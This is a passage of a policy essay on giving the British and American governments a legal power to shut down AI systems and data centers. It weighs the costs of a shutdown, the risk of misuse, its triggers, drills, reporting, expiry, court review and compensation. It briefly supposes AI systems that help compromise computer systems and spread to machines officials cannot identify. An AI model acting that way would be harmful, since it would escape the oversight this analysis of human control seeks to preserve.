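An American stop power would matter much more than a British one, because it would directly reach the leading American developers and many of their data centers. It would also remove the need to rely on existing law, which may not allow a halt. A president acting under a clear statute would be in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, and a developer could no longer rely on the major questions doctrine.

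Giving the government a clear power to stop AI systems would remove some of the protection developers have now, which is a reason for caution. Currently, the government would have to stretch an old law to stop them. Once Congress grants the power clearly, a court is likely to enforce only the limits in the new statute.

### The case for a rehearsed power

Supporters can argue that a government in a serious AI emergency will try to stop the system whether or not the law allows it. Roosevelt closed the banks under a law that barely applied, and the Dutch minister supervised a chipmaker under a law about keeping goods available. When a government improvises like this, nobody has tested the procedure, companies do not know what to expect, and the government may acquire a precedent much broader than the emergency required. A legislature that writes the law in advance can choose the limits calmly.

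This argument is stronger on preparation. British ministers could already close a data center under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, but only once an emergency has begun or is about to begin. They cannot use that Act to make companies install equipment or hold drills in advance. Sobel's clause would fill this gap, and if a planned shutdown does not work, drills might reveal the problem while there is still time to fix it.

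Miotti also argues that Britain cannot be sovereign over AI unless it can "pull the plug" on threats within its borders. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest data center market, so attackers could plausibly run a system there. The United States showed how dependent Britain is on other governments' decisions when it withdrew foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 in June, as Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and committee chair, reminded the Commons soon afterwards. But a British stop power would not have restored that access, so it would address only part of the concern about sovereignty.

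The value of a shutdown depends heavily on whether it would work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that closing a group of data centers would cost £1 billion and a catastrophe would cost £50 billion. The shutdown is worth ordering when

chance of catastrophe × chance that the shutdown prevents it × £50 billion > £1 billion.

If the shutdown has a 50 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, it is worth ordering once the chance of a catastrophe is above 4 percent. If most copies of the system run abroad and the shutdown has only a 10 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

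A minister who shuts down an AI system over a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may therefore be right, even though 19 out of 20 such shutdowns would later look unnecessary. This makes a stop power politically difficult to use well, because a minister who acts promptly will usually have no visible catastrophe to point to afterward, and a cautious one might wait for more certainty than the situation allows.

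### The case against

The most serious objection is that a minister could misuse a shutdown power to threaten a developer over something unrelated to safety, such as its politics or the terms of a government contract, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Sobel's definition of catastrophic risk includes significant damage to "intelligence capabilities", a phrase a minister might interpret too broadly. The requirement that an AI system has already helped compromise a computer system is better protection, because a court could check whether this had happened.

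A shutdown could also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Onwurah told the Commons that, according to the competition regulator, Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of the British public cloud market. Many public bodies depend on them. Closing a data center because of one AI system could cut off hospitals and government departments whose services run in the same building. Turning off only the AI system would be much safer, but may not be possible if officials can't tell which machines it is using or if it has spread to others.

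The shutdown equipment would be a target, because an attacker who broke into the minister's secure channel might be able to turn off data centers across the country. In the same Commons debate, MPs worried about remote kill switches in imported Chinese buses. A legally required switch raises the same concern, though engineers could reduce the risk by having staff at the site confirm each order.

Critics can also argue that the power would be useless against the most important systems. A British minister could not switch off a model running in Texas, and closing British data centers would do little to stop that model from attacking British hospitals. Smith argues that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. This understates Britain's position a little, because Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is American. A British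 order to pause training could apply to managers there, even if the chips were in another country.

Smith also warns that new powers could make companies slower to release models in Britain. Smith cites a study that found developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The higher EU figure is consistent with heavier regulation causing more delay, though other differences between the two markets could also explain it. The risk of delay is a better argument against testing every model before release than against an emergency power that a government rarely uses. Equipment and drills would add some costs for data centers but probably would not be the main reason to withhold a model.

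The objections about foreign systems and delay do not seem strong enough to reject a stop power altogether, but they suggest that a British one should have modest aims, such as stopping attacks that run on British machines and gaining time while ministers contact other governments. The objection about misuse is stronger, and the answer to it depends on how the law is written.

### Trigger and decision-maker

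A law that lets the government stop AI systems should state what facts must exist before the power can be used, as Canada's Emergencies Act does and the American National Emergencies Act does not. It should also rule out using the power to settle a contract dispute or punish a company for its public statements. Judge Lin could rule for Anthropic partly because the Pentagon's own memo mentioned the company's behavior in the press, but a more careful official would have left that out.

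Sobel's trigger is too narrow, because it does not cover a model that has not yet been released. Clement-Jones's covers such a model only after it has helped cause a compromise. One solution is to have two triggers. A finding that a model has dangerous capabilities could justify a short pause in its training or release, and evidence of an attack could justify a shutdown. The law should also specify how likely the catastrophe must be. A court might not consider a 5 percent chance a "reasonable likelihood", even when a shutdown would do more good than harm.

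A single minister can act quickly but has political interests. Requiring a second body to agree would reduce misuse but might make the power unusable, as the Treasury found with the Bank of England in 1957. A better arrangement would let the minister start a shutdown alone and let an independent body end it a few days later.

The person who supplies the evidence should not also be negotiating with the company, as the Pentagon's official was doing with Anthropic. The Commons committee's division of work between ministers, the AI Security Institute and a regulator would avoid this. It may also be wiser than Clement-Jones's plan to give the institute enforcement powers, because developers currently volunteer their models for the institute to test and might share less if it could also suspend their products.

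### Drills and reporting

Powers seem to fade most when using them takes staff and expertise that governments fail to keep. Regular exercises are the obvious remedy and the best feature of Sobel's clause, but the clause requires them only of the companies. Ministers and officials also need to practice, since someone has to recognize the emergency, identify the right machines and decide what to do about hospitals whose systems run in the same building. A regulator that dealt with developers every week would keep more of this knowledge than an emergency team that meets twice a year.

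Drills may also make the power work better as a threat, because they would ease Ayres and Braithwaite's worry about untested sanctions. If officials turned off part of a data center in an exercise, companies would see that the sanction works without anyone having to use it in a dispute.

Sobel's seven-day reporting deadline is much better than the government's annual count of vendor directions. The vendor clauses would allow the kind of secrecy that hid the use of section 94 of the Telecommunications Act. Some secrecy is reasonable during an attack. Under another amendment in the June debate, on cyber threats from foreign states, sensitive material would go to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The same approach would work for AI shutdowns, because someone outside the government would always know that ministers had used the power.

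### Expiry, court review and compensation

Neither shutdown clause has an expiry date, which is probably their largest flaw. American emergencies that needed only yearly renewal have lasted for decades. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and a shutdown order could easily work the same way.

The expiry rule in the government's vendor clauses is weaker than it looks. Urgent regulations would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them, but they only list who can receive directions, and anything ministers had already done under them would remain valid. The 28 days also exclude any break in which either House is away for more than four days, so regulations made just before a six-week summer recess could last about 70 days without approval.

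A permanent power with a short time limit on each order would be safer than a power that itself expires, and would give most of the same protection. The Defense Production Act was not in force during the Gulf War because Congress had not renewed it, and a power to stop AI systems could lapse at an equally bad time.

Court review needs to be quicker than it was in the American and Canadian cases to be useful. Sobel's clause leaves the operator to apply to the High Court after the fact. The law could instead require the minister to seek a judge's permission to continue a shutdown after, say, 72 hours. Clement-Jones's proposal for appeals against fines under the national security part of the Bill is a useful model. A tribunal would reconsider the whole decision, not just whether it was lawful, and could examine secret evidence in a closed hearing. Judges may still defer to ministers on national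 security, but they would at least have to look at the evidence while the order was in force.

Compensation would make the power fairer and probably easier to use. Section 706 of the Communications Act entitles owners to just compensation, whereas Sobel's clause lets the High Court award it but does not require it to. If most justified shutdowns turn out to have been unnecessary, most of the businesses they affect will have done nothing wrong. The data center's other customers have the best claim to be paid. A developer whose carelessness caused the emergency has a much weaker claim, and paying it in full would give it less reason to be careful. A legal duty to pay would also give the Treasury a reason to question a shutdown that another minister wanted mainly for show.
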